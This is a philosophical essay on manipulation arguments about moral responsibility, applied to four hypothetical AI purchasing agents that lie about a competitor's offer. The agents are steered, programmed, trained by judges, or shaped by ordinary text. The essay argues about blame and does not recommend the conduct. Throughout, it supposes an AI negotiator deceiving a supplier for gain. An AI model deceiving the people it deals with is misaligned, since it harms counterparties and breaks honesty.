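In all four models, the purchasing agent tells the same lie about a competitor's offer, for the same selfish reasons. If some of the models deserve blame and others don't, it must be because of where those reasons came from or because of the agent's circumstances. One can test a proposed explanation by removing the feature it relies on, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the judgment about blame changes.

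### Model 1 and Model 2: steering and built-in selfishness

Engineers steer Model 1 just before it lies, whereas Model 2's makers finished their work long before. Somebody intended the lie in both cases, so the two don't differ in that respect. They differ in timing, and in that steering interferes with an agent that already has its own way of deciding.

Time by itself makes no difference. If Model 2's makers kept the finished model on a disk for ten years before anyone ran it, the delay wouldn't make it any more blameworthy. But Plum is living and acting during the decades between his programming and the murder. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, points out that people can become responsible for acting on implanted attitudes once they have had a chance to get rid of them, learn to resist them or fit them in with their other values. Plum has had many such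 chances in Case 2 and none in Case 1. A model with fixed weights gets few, however old it is, so the delay may matter for Plum but not for Model 2.

Fischer's reason for separating Case 1 from Case 2 also depends on what Plum did before the murder. Fischer thinks people make a way of reasoning, or *mechanism*, their own by taking responsibility for it. By the time of the murder in Case 2, Plum has done this with the reasoning his programming gave him, but in Case 1 he hasn't done it with the reasoning the button press produces.

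Pereboom answers that Plum owns his reasoning as much in Case 1 as in Case 2. A fan who behaves badly after his team loses is still using his own mechanism, and so is an academic who is unusually generous after a journal accepts her paper. If every momentary outside influence replaced the mechanism, people would not be responsible for much of what they do in a good or bad mood, which Fischer wouldn't want to say. But if only the button press replaces it, Fischer seems to be distinguishing mechanisms according to the verdict he wants.

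Pereboom's answer is convincing for Model 1, at least when the steering is moderate. The engineers only add a vector, and the same weights process the same text before and after they add it. Model 2 also poses a problem for Fischer. It began work with its dispositions already fixed, and if it accepts that others can fairly blame it, that may only be because training rewarded it for saying so. In that case, Model 2 hasn't taken responsibility for its mechanism in Fischer's sense, and his reason for blaming Plum in Case 2 doesn't apply to it.

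Fischer doesn't think he needs a complete account of the difference. He compares compatibilists to a football team that starts the last quarter two touchdowns ahead and will still win if it loses that quarter by one touchdown. If compatibilism is attractive enough on other grounds, it is reasonable to believe that Cases 1 and 2 differ somehow. That may be a good reason not to give up compatibilism, but it doesn't help anyone decide which models to blame.

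Other compatibilists appeal to bypassing. In one of Mele's cases, psychologists erase the values of Sally, one of the gentlest people on Earth, while she sleeps, and replace them with a killer's. The next day she decides to kill her neighbour George, finds that the plan fits her values perfectly, and carries it out. On a *bypassing view*, Sally isn't responsible because the psychologists bypassed her capacities to assess, endorse and revise what she cares about. Model 2 had no such capacities to bypass when its makers gave it its objective.

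However, bypassing doesn't always excuse. Mele also describes Carl, who has resolved not to eat snacks for six months. Once a day a manipulator gives him a resistible urge to have one, using subliminal messages, and he gives in about 5% of the time. Carl often gets such urges anyway, and it would be odd if his responsibility for a snack depended on which kind of urge he had. Mele therefore proposes a set of conditions that are together enough to rule out responsibility:

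- For years, the agent's values ruled out even a desire to do this kind of thing.
- She was responsible for having those values.
- Recent bypassing, to which she didn't consent, suddenly and radically changed her values so that the action attracted her.
- The change either left her unable to bring herself to do otherwise, or left her able to only because of other new values.

Sally fits this description. Plum in the 2014 version of Case 1 probably doesn't, because he was often selfish already, and Model 1 clearly doesn't, because it often bargains hard. Stronger steering could turn an honest negotiator into a liar, and a bypassing view would then excuse the negotiator. But Pereboom needs a mild intervention, because he wants Plum to act in character. Bypassing gives little reason to excuse an agent after a mild intervention. Buckareff would still distinguish Model 1 from Model 2, because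 he thinks direct manipulation prevents a decision from being the agent's own.

### Model 2 and Model 3: a planned lie and an unplanned one

Model 2's makers intended it to someday tell a lie like this one, while the judges who trained Model 3 only wanted a tough negotiator. This difference matters on some *manipulator-focused views*, which explain an agent's reduced responsibility by how the action relates to someone else's will. De Marco and Cyr (2024) examine several of these views in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*.

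Robyn Repko Waller gives the simplest version, on which an agent deserves less blame for an action if another agent effectively intended it and intervened to bring it about, unless the first agent deliberately got the other to intend it. By this condition, Model 2 deserves less blame for its lie, but Model 3 does not, since nobody intended Model 3's lie. The condition also covers ordinary influences. If Carl eats a chocolate bar because a friend suggested it, he deserves less blame for eating it. Likewise, a model would deserve less blame for lying if a company told it to lie, and the condition does not distinguish telling the model to lie from programming it to lie.

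De Marco and Cyr test such views with variations on Sally's case. In one, a second neighbour, Henry, sees her disposing of George's body, and she kills him too, which the psychologists hadn't planned or foreseen. In another, the psychologists got the wrong address and meant to change somebody else. Anyone who excuses Sally for the killing the psychologists planned will presumably excuse her for these killings as well, but on Waller's view she has no excuse for them, because nobody intended them.

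The same test works for models. Suppose Model 2 lies to the supplier its makers had in mind, and an hour later tells a similar lie to a supplier they had never heard of. It would be strange to excuse only the planned lie. One could reply that the later lie still fits the makers' general intention, but then Model 3's lie fits its judges' intention too, and the difference between the models disappears. Even a general intention doesn't cover every case. De Marco and Cyr imagine psychologists who want their subject to bake a pie for a neighbour but accidentally turn the subject into a murderer.

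Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias rely on causes instead of the content of an intention. On their view, an agent is fully responsible only if the *causal source* of the action lies in the agent. The source is the earlier cause with the strongest connection to the action. A connection is stronger when changes in the cause better predict changes in the effect. For example, a champion's choice of target predicts where the dart will land much better than a beginner's does. A connection is also stronger when it survives more changes in the surroundings. Without medical help nearby, a shot to the heart and a shot to the leg may both kill, but an ambulance is more likely to save the person shot in the leg.

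In Mele's story of the fertilised egg, the goddess is the source of what the man, Ernie, does thirty years later. A surprising text message could distract Ernie from carrying out his own decision, but the goddess would have foreseen the message and designed him differently. Real developers, by contrast, often can't predict how training will turn out, so a finished model's own decision may be more closely connected with its lie than anything its developers decided.

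This would put the source of the lie inside many real models, but luck creates a problem for the view. De Marco and Cyr imagine a novice neurosurgeon who tries to turn a gentle woman into a killer and succeeds by chance. Most of his next patients die. On this view, the source of the murder is the woman's own decision because his plan was so likely to fail, so she has no excuse. Yet she seems as blameless as Sally. If Model 2 is blameless when its makers are experts, it should also be blameless when they are amateurs who got lucky.

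Gideon Yaffe emphasises that a manipulator keeps track of the victim. An indoctrinator will correct a prisoner who strays from the intended attitudes, while someone who acquires those attitudes through misfortune is free to drift away from them. AI companies similarly test their models and retrain those that misbehave. But monitoring can't be what excuses Sally, since she seems just as blameless if the psychologists die immediately after the operation. Nor would Model 2 become blameworthy if its makers went bankrupt and lost access to it. In Frankfurt's example, Black monitors Jones and stands ready to interfere, yet Jones is still to blame.

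Intention therefore doesn't clearly separate Model 2 from Model 3, but bypassing might. Model 2's makers fixed its objective at the start, while Model 3 had already learned a great deal before preference-based training began. If Model 3 had values of its own by then, and training overrode them, it has an excuse that Model 2 lacks. That would be unexpected in Pereboom's series, which runs from the most intrusive manipulation to the least. The AI series doesn't quite follow that order, because a developer can intervene late in training without intending any particular act.

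### Model 3 and Model 4: somebody's influence and nobody's

The judges wanted Model 3 to deal sharply, but nobody wanted Model 4 to. To isolate this difference, suppose the judges preferred honest bargaining, but a software fault reversed their recorded choices. Training then rewards sharp dealing and produces the same weights as in Model 3. If Model 3 was blameless, it is hard to believe that the fault makes the resulting model blameworthy.

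This is a version of Pereboom's undesigned machine. People with manipulator-focused views often accept the verdict he finds implausible. They excuse Sally but hold Natalie responsible after the electromagnetic storm.

Xiaofei Liu (2022) argues that they are right, using a case called Machine Induction, which De Marco discusses. Plum grows up surrounded by radio signals sent out at random by a machine that nobody designed or controls. The signals shape his character and prompt particular thoughts, but he reasons like an ordinary person and meets the compatibilist conditions. He kills White. Liu sees no relevant difference between these signals and the other causes in a deterministic world, so a compatibilist should hold Plum responsible. If Plum is blameless when neuroscientists send the signals, it must be because neuroscientists are sending them.

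Liu also uses the case to pose a dilemma for supporters of bypassing views. If they excuse Plum in Machine Induction, they must excuse everyone in a deterministic world and give up compatibilism. If they don't excuse him, they must also hold him responsible when a manipulator sends the same signals.

De Marco replies that the answer depends on what the signals do. If they suddenly reverse Plum's values, as the psychologists reversed Sally's, a bypassing view excuses him without excusing everyone else, because determinism doesn't put ordinary people through sudden reversals. This version also counts against manipulator-focused views, since Plum seems blameless even though there is no manipulator. If the signals only affect him as a friend's provoking remark would, he is responsible, and De Marco doesn't find it very counterintuitive to say the same when a person sends them. Influences of intermediate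 strength could reduce Plum's responsibility without removing it.

De Marco is less sure what to say if a manipulator nudges Plum weakly throughout his life until he kills White. He observes that advertisers repeatedly nudge us to buy their products, and we don't usually think this excuses what we buy. But he adds that many weak signals in quick succession could amount to a strong one, especially if Plum had no chance to resist or absorb the changes. Training a model is rather like this, because each update changes the weights slightly, thousands of updates can change the model's behaviour completely, and the model has no chance to reconsider between them. De Marco's reasoning therefore gives a model a good excuse if it was committed to honesty before the faulty software trained it, but not if it had no commitments for the training to reverse.

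There was nothing to reverse when Model 4's pretraining began, because its weights were random. The table applies both kinds of view to the four models.

| | Does a manipulator-focused view excuse it? | Does a bypassing view excuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes, at least partly | Only if steering greatly changed its values |
| Model 2 | Yes, at least partly, if its makers had enough control | No |
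| Model 3 | Only if wanting a style of bargaining is enough | Only if training overrode values it already had |
| Model 4 | No | No |

To excuse the first three models and blame the fourth, one could adopt a manipulator-focused view on which a general intention is enough to excuse. But one would then have to blame Natalie, as well as a model that became a liar through a software fault. Bypassing views handle those cases better, provided there were earlier values to override, but they don't excuse Ernie, because the goddess finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass. De Marco and Cyr conclude that every existing view has some counterintuitive result. There may still be a relevant difference between the cases, but their conclusion shows how hard it is to name one that withstands every counterexample.

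### One agent or all of them

Latham and Tierney, in *Defusing Existential and Universal Threats to Compatibilism*, look for the difference in how many agents are affected. They call manipulation *existential* if it affects at least one agent but not all. In Cases 1 to 3 only Plum is manipulated, whereas the determinism in Case 4 is *universal*.

This matters on the account of responsibility in P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). To be responsible, on this account, is to be an appropriate target of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, which belong to ordinary human relationships. We can excuse Plum because neuroscientists manipulated him and still blame other people, but if we excuse him because determinism is true, we have to excuse everyone, and so give up or change the practice of blaming. Strawson thought we were too deeply committed to our relationships to take that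 possibility seriously.

Latham and Tierney argue that Pereboom faces a dilemma if he tries to make the cases match. He could make the manipulation universal, so that neuroscientists manipulate everybody in Cases 1 and 2, themselves included, and communities train everybody in Case 3. The cases would then resemble Case 4, but a follower of Strawson would no longer agree that Plum is blameless, since excusing him would again mean excusing everyone. Or he could make Plum the only determined person in Case 4. A follower of Strawson might then excuse Plum, but nothing would follow about a world in which everyone is determined.

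Pereboom thinks good relationships could survive without basic desert. Latham and Tierney reply that even he expects our practices to need some revision, and that their argument requires no greater difference than this. They add that if he has to show separately that we could live without basic desert, the manipulation argument no longer refutes compatibilism by itself.

Their argument is strongest for people who accept Strawson's account. Anyone who thinks that blame must be justified by some further fact about the agent can object that what we would lose by excusing everyone doesn't show that anyone deserves blame. Latham and Tierney accept that such people can't use their argument as it stands. Case 3 also fits the argument poorly, because a community that trains Plum to be selfish presumably trains its other children too.

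Training is universal among artificial agents of the kind discussed here, but existential among all agents, since humans haven't been through it. People could excuse every trained system and still resent and thank one another. So the consideration that protects human responsibility in Latham and Tierney's argument doesn't extend to machines.

They do discuss exemptions for very large groups, and they expect our practices to break down if we tried to excuse 99.9% of agents, partly because people would struggle to distinguish this from excusing everybody, and partly because blaming only the remaining 0.1% would be nearly useless. Artificial agents could one day outnumber people by a thousand to one, but neither reason would clearly apply to excusing them. We would often be able to tell people from machines, and blame could still serve its usual purpose among people.

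A better guide is their example of a world with two populations of equal size, in which someone has manipulated everyone in Population A and nobody in Population B. On discovering this, B might excuse A, or might decide that the manipulation is irrelevant because its relationships with A work well. Members of A might go on blaming one another even if B excused them. Latham and Tierney have no firm view about which would happen. If people and trained systems came to depend on each other as friends and colleagues do, excusing all the systems would disrupt many relationships, and Strawson's argument would begin to apply to them too. On this approach, whether Model 3 is responsible could depend partly on how people and machines live together, even if nothing inside the model changed.

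### A conclusion about everyone and a conclusion about machines

The AI series could support either of two conclusions. The *general conclusion*, which is Pereboom's own extended to machines, is that no agent deserves blame if factors beyond its control determine what it does, whether training or an ordinary childhood produced the agent. The *restricted conclusion* is that ordinary human beings sometimes deserve blame but trained systems never do, because the work of others produced their motives.

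Pereboom's chain can't establish the restricted conclusion, even though it may look like the more modest of the two. His last step leads from Plum in Case 3 to Plum in Case 4, who is an ordinary human being. Anyone who uses the chain to excuse agents trained by others, but still wants to blame ordinary people, has to reject that step. They therefore need a relevant difference between Case 3 and Case 4, and Pereboom says there isn't one.

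Stopping the chain earlier wouldn't help. Someone who follows Fischer and blames Plum from Case 2 onwards can still hold human beings responsible, but can no longer use the manipulation argument to excuse Models 2 and 3. They could excuse these models by pointing to something that Plum has and the models lack, such as consciousness, but that would be an argument about machines in general and would apply equally to a model that nobody had manipulated.

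The difference also has to group Model 4 with Plum in Case 3. Other people's intentions can't be the difference, since nobody intended Model 4 to be ready to lie. Having makers would meet the requirement, because every artificial agent has them. But parents also make a child on purpose, and it is unclear why being made should excuse an agent from blame for a motive its makers never chose.

A more promising candidate is that a training update changes a model's weights whether or not the model would accept the change on reflection, while a growing child can increasingly question what adults say. This difference would separate Model 4 from most people. But it would excuse Plum in Case 3 only if his community conditioned him without engaging his judgement. Infants also absorb a great deal before they can question anything. And the difference would stop excusing machines if developers found a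 way to train them that depended on their considered agreement. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument from programmed objectives similarly relies on a claimed difference between robots and people and does not use Pereboom's chain.

### No difference and too small a difference

If two cases are the same in every respect that bears on responsibility, they must receive the same verdict. If Case 1 matches Case 2 in every such respect, Case 2 matches Case 3, and Case 3 matches Case 4, then Case 1 matches Case 4, and the same reasoning holds for any number of steps. Pereboom's argument has this form and is logically valid.

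Replacing "no relevant difference" with "too small a difference to matter" would be a mistake. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. Similarly, suppose engineers can set the steering strength α anywhere from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.01. At 0 the agent is unsteered and, we may suppose, responsible for its lies. At 10 it produces the same sentence whatever anyone tells it, and it clearly isn't responsible. No single step seems to matter. If that were enough to carry a verdict from one setting to the next, we could start at 0 and show that the agent is responsible at 10, or start at 10 and show that it isn't responsible at 0.

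This worry applies to some of the support for Pereboom's steps. He argues, for example, that a delay of forty years can't make Plum responsible for the murder. That is right if only the delay changes. But if each year gives Plum a little more opportunity to reconsider his selfishness, his responsibility could grow gradually, and the lack of a sharp boundary wouldn't show that forty years make no difference.

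A chain of cases can also obscure differences that matter only in combination. Marcela Herdova argues that Ernie isn't responsible because he is the goddess's tool, and she lists several features that help make an agent a tool. For example, the controller secretly ensures what the agent does, has an interest in it, and could have had the agent do something else. No single feature has to be decisive, but enough of them together can remove or greatly reduce responsibility. On an account like this, Model 1 has most of the features, Model 3 has fewer and Model 4 fewer still. Each step could seem unimportant because it removes only a feature or two, even though the models at either end differ a great deal.

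Pereboom's best defense is to compare the first and last cases directly. His undesigned-machine case simultaneously removes every feature that depends on a controller's intentions, and he expects us to excuse Plum all the same. If he is right, those features don't matter even in combination. The equivalent question for the AI series is whether Model 1 and Model 4 differ in a way that could justify blaming only Model 4. Bypassing could still be such a difference if the steering is strong enough to override the agent's values. If the steering is mild, the more natural candidate is that somebody else planned Model 1's lie. People with manipulator-focused views and their critics disagree about whether that matters.

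### If the verdict doesn't carry over

Matt King, Stephen Kearns and Markus Schlosser argue that we can't extend our verdict on manipulated agents to ordinary determined ones. We seem to excuse manipulated people because somebody secretly controls them, they point out, and this reason doesn't apply when nobody does. They make this argument without proposing a new condition for responsibility. Matheson (2018), in *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments*, calls it the *no generalization objection*.

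Patrick Todd replies that secret control may only help us notice that an agent isn't free. The agent may be unfree because of something else, which he shares with ordinary determined agents. Matheson thinks this reply undermines the original verdict. If we excused Ernie because the goddess controlled him, and then learn that her control is irrelevant, we need a new reason to excuse him.

Matheson supports this with a variation on the Ernie case. A designer who enjoys the look of fertilised eggs makes one exactly like Ernie's, with no idea what sort of person it will become. The egg becomes Lenny, who does what Ernie did. Matheson sees no clear reason to excuse Lenny, and concludes that design removes responsibility only when the designer's knowledge gives her control. Model 4 is much like Lenny. Its developers built it deliberately, but they didn't know that ordinary text would make it ready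 to lie. If they had known and gone ahead because they wanted a liar, it would be more like Ernie.

Someone who finds Lenny and Ernie equally blameless, or equally blameworthy, won't accept this. The two men are physically identical and do the same thing, so Matheson has to let responsibility depend on what a stranger knew before either was born. He also has to deal with Pereboom's undesigned machine, which has no knowledge, so he allows that a force without intentions can still control someone, as such forces control a person's heartbeat. This makes control less useful for separating Model 3 from Model 4, since one could say that the text controlled Model 4.

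Matheson's *control argument* against compatibilism doesn't use a no-difference step. Ernie meets every plausible condition that compatibilists have proposed so far, and he seems blameless. Matheson infers from this that compatibilism is false, even if the verdict about Ernie doesn't carry over to ordinary people.

Mele had already objected to this kind of inference, arguing that a counterexample to every existing set of conditions doesn't show that nobody will find a better set. Matheson replies that nobody could ever refute a philosophical position if they first had to rule out every condition that anyone might propose later. He adds that Mele doesn't follow this rule himself, since Mele uses Beth, the brainwashed philosopher, to argue that responsibility depends on history, without ruling out every future theory that denies this.

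Matheson is right that compatibilists owe an answer and can't just wait for a better theory. But compatibilism could still be true even if every current list of conditions is incomplete. The control argument is more damaging to the lists than to compatibilism itself. If Model 2 meets all the conditions on such a list and is still blameless because of how its makers built it, then meeting those conditions isn't enough to make an AI system blameworthy, whatever we decide about Model 4 or human beings.

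## Reading the series from the other end

Pereboom starts with a man whom neuroscientists have just manipulated, judges him blameless, and carries that judgment over to ordinary people. Michael McKenna agrees that no difference between neighbouring cases bears on responsibility, but he starts with the ordinary person. De Marco and Cyr summarise his 2008 argument, which runs as follows:

1. An open-minded inquirer has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in Case 4, so she should be undecided about him.
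2. No difference between neighbouring cases bears on responsibility.
3. Therefore she should also be undecided about Plum in Case 1.

McKenna starts with an inquirer who is undecided about whether Plum is responsible in Case 4, because claiming that Plum is responsible would assume compatibilism is true. Being undecided is enough, since Pereboom's argument requires the inquirer to judge that Plum is blameless in Case 1. Matheson calls McKenna's argument the "reverse generalisation argument".

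McKenna also has to explain why Plum seems so clearly blameless in Case 1. He suggests that our intuitions about responsibility developed along with our everyday practices and become unreliable in situations very unlike everyday life. To show that we hold people responsible for characters they didn't choose, he describes a girl, Ann, who watches a parent die of cancer. The experience shapes her character, and we still hold her responsible as an adult. Supporters of the reversal often add that parenthood or religious conversion can change people radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled. These examples give McKenna only limited support, because nobody in them arranges a murder, and new parents have often chosen to have a child.

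### Can an undecided person stay undecided?

Pereboom published a reply alongside McKenna's article in 2008, and the two have continued the debate since. McKenna's undecided inquirer is the kind of person Pereboom hopes to persuade with a manipulation case. He thinks she should see what she can learn from Case 1 before she applies judgments from other cases to it. In his later response to Fischer, he adds that intuitions about ordinary cases shouldn't count for more than intuitions about manipulated people while the question is open.

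McKenna thinks that if we consider both the hidden causes of Plum's decision and Plum's abilities as an agent, we will reach a "dialectical stalemate". Moore explains that McKenna counts this as a win for compatibilists, because Pereboom is the one trying to prove something. In a 2014 rejoinder, which Moore also quotes, McKenna describes Plum in Case 4 more fully. Plum could feel remorse, ambivalence or "delicious pride" about the murder, and his moral development may have been as rich as any healthy person's. McKenna hopes these details will make Plum seem responsible. An undecided person who can be swayed by a vivid story about neuroscientists can also be swayed the other way by a vivid description of an ordinary murderer.

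One can put the disagreement in terms of evidence. If the no-difference steps are correct, Plum is responsible in all four cases or in none, so the inquirer needs only one probability that he is blameless. Suppose she starts at 50%, then considers Case 1 and has a strong feeling that Plum is blameless. If she is three times as likely to have that feeling when he is blameless as when he isn't, she should be 75% confident that he is blameless. If she is equally likely to have it either way, she should stay at 50%.

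Pereboom is therefore right that someone who starts out undecided doesn't have to stay that way. But McKenna's remarks about everyday practices give such a person a reason to treat the feeling as weak evidence. The details of the manipulation may matter too. Matheson believes McKenna's reversal fails against his reading of the 2001 case, in which the neuroscientists control Plum's thoughts from start to finish.

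Moore objects that a stalemate isn't good enough for compatibilists, because they are also competing with libertarians. Compatibilists have to explain why it wouldn't matter if factors beyond our control determined everything we do, whereas libertarians deny that such factors determine our free actions. Moore grants that libertarianism has other problems, such as explaining how a decision that involves chance can be under our control. His objection is about which theory is more attractive overall, so McKenna could accept it and still say that Pereboom hasn't refuted compatibilism.

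Moore also has a direct argument against the hard-line reply. Suppose a scientist moves Plum's arm so that it shoots White, although Plum has no wish to kill her. Even hard-liners excuse Plum. The scientist then intervenes one step earlier in the chain of causes each time, until the intervention is in Plum's brain. Moore expects us to go on excusing Plum. Engineers could do the same to the purchasing agent. They could first change its message after it has written the truth, then alter its last layer, and finally steer it before it considers its reply. But at some point the agent begins to lie for its own reasons, which is the difference hard-liners care about. The first and last interventions may differ in a way that matters even if no single step seems to matter.

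### Two uncertain ends

Model 4 is the purchasing agent whose readiness to lie came from ordinary text. McKenna's argument seems to apply to it unchanged. If we have no decisive reason to deny that Model 4 is responsible, and no difference between the models affects responsibility, we should be undecided about Model 1 too.

With human beings, however, an established practice supports the argument. We normally blame people who murder for money, and someone undecided about Plum in Case 4 is wondering whether determinism should make us stop. We have no comparable practice of giving AI systems what they deserve. People complain about chatbots and companies retrain them, but they can do so without thinking that a chatbot deserves blame. Someone undecided about Model 4 may simply have no idea how to judge an AI system.

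Our reactions to Model 1 are no more reliable than our reactions to Model 4. Many people would immediately excuse Model 1, but some of them would excuse any machine, steered or not, so their verdict is not evidence about steering. McKenna argues that our intuitions about Case 1 are unreliable because the case is unfamiliar. At least the last case in Pereboom's series is familiar, but all four AI cases are unfamiliar. If unfamiliarity is a reason to distrust our reactions to Case 1, it is also a reason to distrust our reactions to all four models.

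A stalemate also settles less in the AI case. McKenna treats compatibilism as surviving if Pereboom's attack fails. Nobody can similarly claim to defend the accepted view of what AI systems deserve, so people who think a model can deserve blame and people who think it can't must both argue for their position.

We could try to start from the human series by comparing Model 4 with Plum in Case 4. By stipulation, Model 4 meets every requirement for deserving blame that both sides accept, so anyone undecided about Plum needs a reason to judge Model 4 differently. One possible reason is that Model 4 learned about people from written accounts instead of living among them. If a man who grew up alone in a library lied to the first supplier he met, we might blame him less because he had never seen what lies do to people. This would excuse him only if it left him with a poor understanding of what he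 was doing, and we have stipulated that Model 4 understands well enough.

The comparison gives the AI series a starting point about as firm as McKenna's, but only if we stipulate that the agent is like Plum in these ways. For a real system, we would first have to show that it is. Followers of Strawson might require more than this likeness, because they think responsibility also depends on the relationships in which we resent and thank one another.

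### Programmed characters in fiction

Fiction offers another way to test our reactions to programmed agents. The holographic Doctor in the television series *Star Trek: Voyager* acts as he does because an engineer programmed him. Moore examines Sofia Jeppsson's 2020 defence of the hard-line reply. Jeppsson thinks we don't react to the Doctor as we react to Plum. As we watch the Doctor face decisions and weigh his reasons, we come to see things from his point of view and stop thinking about the engineer. Pereboom's short descriptions give us no comparable sense of what it is like to be Plum.

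Jeppsson also argues that we should take the agent's point of view when we judge responsibility. Suppose Plum learns that he is following a program. He still has to decide whether to kill White, and it doesn't help him to think that whatever he does will be what the program made him do. He can only weigh the money against the wrongness of murder. Jeppsson thinks we should judge him from this point of view too, rather than from a "detached causal perspective", because we need to see things as other people do to be good friends to them.

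But fiction can mislead us. The audience sees and hears a human actor playing the Doctor, and the writers want people to care about him. We might respond the same way to a character with no inner life. The Doctor also isn't a perfect match for Plum in Case 2, because his programmer didn't plan his particular decisions. He is closer to Model 3, whose trainers wanted a certain kind of negotiator and had no specific lie in mind.

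Moore argues that the agent's own point of view can be mistaken. He imagines that the neuroscientist makes Plum see and feel a sunny beach while Plum is really lying in a laboratory. We wouldn't rely on Plum's experience to judge where he is, so Moore thinks we shouldn't rely on it to judge whether he acts freely. In another example, a bear cub stands up tall and believes it has frightened off a wolf, but the wolf ran from the mother bear behind the cub. Moore thinks people similarly feel free because they don't see what their brains are doing. He adds that friends don't always try to see things our way, and may point out that we are behaving strangely because we have been drinking.

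The beach example works well against anyone who says Plum is free because he feels free, but less well against a compatibilist who appeals to the reasons Plum acted on. Plum is wrong about the beach, but he is right that he wants the money and that he thought about whether to kill for it. To make the hidden causes more vivid, Moore describes a Plum who can observe both his thoughts and the brain events that determine them. Moore finds it intuitive that this Plum isn't responsible, but a compatibilist can reply that Plum has only learned how his brain carries out his reasoning. Moore is more convincing when he says that the causes and the reasons are both real, so we shouldn't ignore either. It might be kind to set Plum's manipulation aside when talking with him, but that doesn't settle whether he deserves to suffer for the murder.

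Language models make the problem with fiction more pressing because they can write about their supposed reasons as fluently as a novelist writes about a character's. A reader may start to see things from the model's point of view, but the fluency of the writing isn't evidence that the model has one. Descriptions of vectors and weights can mislead in the opposite direction, since an equally detailed description of a person's nerve cells would also make it hard to think of her as making a choice.

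### An agent's first free acts

*Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr 2018) uses fiction differently, to show how every agent begins. In Greg Egan's story "Reasons to Be Cheerful", brain damage has left a man named Mark unable to enjoy anything. A doctor repairs his brain with an artificial network based on records of 4,000 dead men. At first Mark likes nearly everything, and rates music of any quality at least 18 out of 20. Later he gains control over his preferences and chooses to fall in love with a woman named Julia. He worries that the choice wasn't really his, but comes to think that everyone has to make a life out of what evolution, parents and chance have given them.

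Cyr turns this thought into an argument. Anyone who ever acts freely must have a first free action. She can't have freely chosen the character behind that action, because she had never acted freely before. So if beings who began to exist can act freely, they can do so from a character they didn't choose. Cyr concludes that manipulated agents can act freely too, provided they have the right structure of desires when they act. By the same reasoning, an AI system that meets Frankfurt's conditions can act freely even though somebody created it.

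One could instead conclude that nobody is ever free. Cyr rejects this because it sets a standard that nothing with a beginning could meet. Pereboom can make a less sweeping reply, agreeing that a first free action comes from an unchosen character but insisting that the character must not determine the action. Cyr's argument shows that an unchosen character doesn't by itself rule out freedom, but not that an agent can be free when that character determines everything the agent does.

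The argument also fits some manipulated agents better than others. Sally, the gentle woman whom psychologists turn into a killer overnight, lost values she already had, whereas a child taking her first free action has lost no such values. A defender of bypassing views can therefore accept what Cyr says about children and still excuse Sally. Model 2 is more like the child, because its makers gave it a selfish objective at the start.

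A model fresh from pretraining resembles Mark in that it can produce many different characters. His doctor says that in theory one could pare his new network down to any of the 4,000 men who contributed to it. But Mark does most of the paring himself, while developers do it for a model. If the model can act freely at all, its first free action will come from a character that others selected, which on Cyr's view doesn't prevent the action from being free.

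Cyr thinks freedom comes in degrees, like control over a tennis serve. People start with little and gain more as they examine and change the characters they started with. A model with fixed weights can't do this in any lasting way, so on Cyr's view it might always have about as much freedom as a beginner, however skilled it became at negotiating. We usually keep children away from serious decisions while they are beginners, but a company may let a new model buy its supplies on the first day.

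### Less blame instead of none

Some philosophers hold that manipulation reduces blame without removing it. Cyr takes this view of Sally, because she has less control over what she is like than someone who hasn't been manipulated. McKenna suggested in 2004 that people manipulated partway through their lives are as responsible as anyone else for what they do afterwards, but are responsible for fewer things, since they aren't responsible for the characters they act from.

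According to De Marco and Cyr, Montminy and Tinney (2018) argue that Plum in Case 1 deserves less blame because doing the right thing is harder for him than for a standard agent. Across many slightly different situations in which he could kill for gain, Plum holds back in relatively few. Researchers could test a model for this. Suppose they write 100 versions of a negotiation in which the purchasing agent would gain by lying, and it tells the truth in 60 of them without steering and in 5 with it. By this measure, steering has made honesty much harder for the agent.

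However, the measure doesn't depend on what caused the difficulty. The four models could in principle perform the same calculation, in which case honesty would be equally hard for all of them. Honesty is also hard for a person who has become a habitual liar through years of his own choices, and we don't usually think this makes his lies less blameworthy. It is also unclear what a standard agent would be for a model. Comparing the model with itself before steering, with another company's model or with a human buyer could give different results.

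Patrick Todd thinks an incompatibilist only needs to show that manipulation reduces the blame Ernie deserves. If it does, and Ernie doesn't differ in any relevant way from ordinary people in a deterministic world, then determinism reduces the blame that everyone deserves, which Todd takes to refute compatibilism. Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney reply that compatibilists can accept that determinism reduces blame. They seem to be right if the dispute is about basic desert, because Pereboom concludes that nobody deserves any blame in that sense, and people who deserve less blame can still deserve some.

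Anyone who wants to reduce blame only for trained systems still needs to identify a relevant difference between them and ordinary people. Cyr's account offers one, since most adults have helped shape their own characters and a model with fixed weights has done little or nothing to shape its own.

In Paul Russell's version of the hard-line reply, the manipulated person is responsible, but the manipulator is in no position to blame him. The engineers who steered Model 1 into lying couldn't reproach it for the lie, though the supplier it deceived could. Model 4's developers would have a better claim to blame it, because they never tried to make it dishonest. But if their tests had shown that it was ready to lie and they had deployed it anyway, the supplier could fairly tell them to blame themselves first.

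## Randomness in training and in output

The purchasing agent in Models 1 to 4 always picks the most probable word-piece, so chance plays no part in its lie. Most real systems pick word-pieces partly at random, and training involves chance too. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible because factors beyond his control determine his decision. Someone could argue that this explanation doesn't cover an AI system whose behaviour depends on chance.

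### Where chance enters

Before pretraining, developers set the network's weights to random numbers, because if all the weights started out the same, many of them would receive identical adjustments and never become different. Developers also shuffle the training text. For both, they normally use a *pseudo-random number generator*, a program that starts from a number called the *seed* and computes a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so the seed fixes both the initial weights and the order of the text.

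In reinforcement learning, chance also affects which attempts a model makes. Suppose the purchasing agent bluffs in 5% of its attempts and makes 16 attempts at one negotiation. There is a 44% chance that none of them contains a bluff, in which case this round of training can't reward bluffing. With a different seed, the same round might include two profitable bluffs. Such differences can grow, because each update changes what the model tries next.

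Hardware adds another kind of variation. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that rounds every result to three digits gets 100 when it adds 0.4 to 100, and still gets 100 when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it gets 101. The chips that run language models split long sums among many processors, and the order of addition can depend on which processor finishes first. Companies also process several customers' requests in a *batch*, and the size of the batch can change how the software splits the sums. One customer's answer can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the system.

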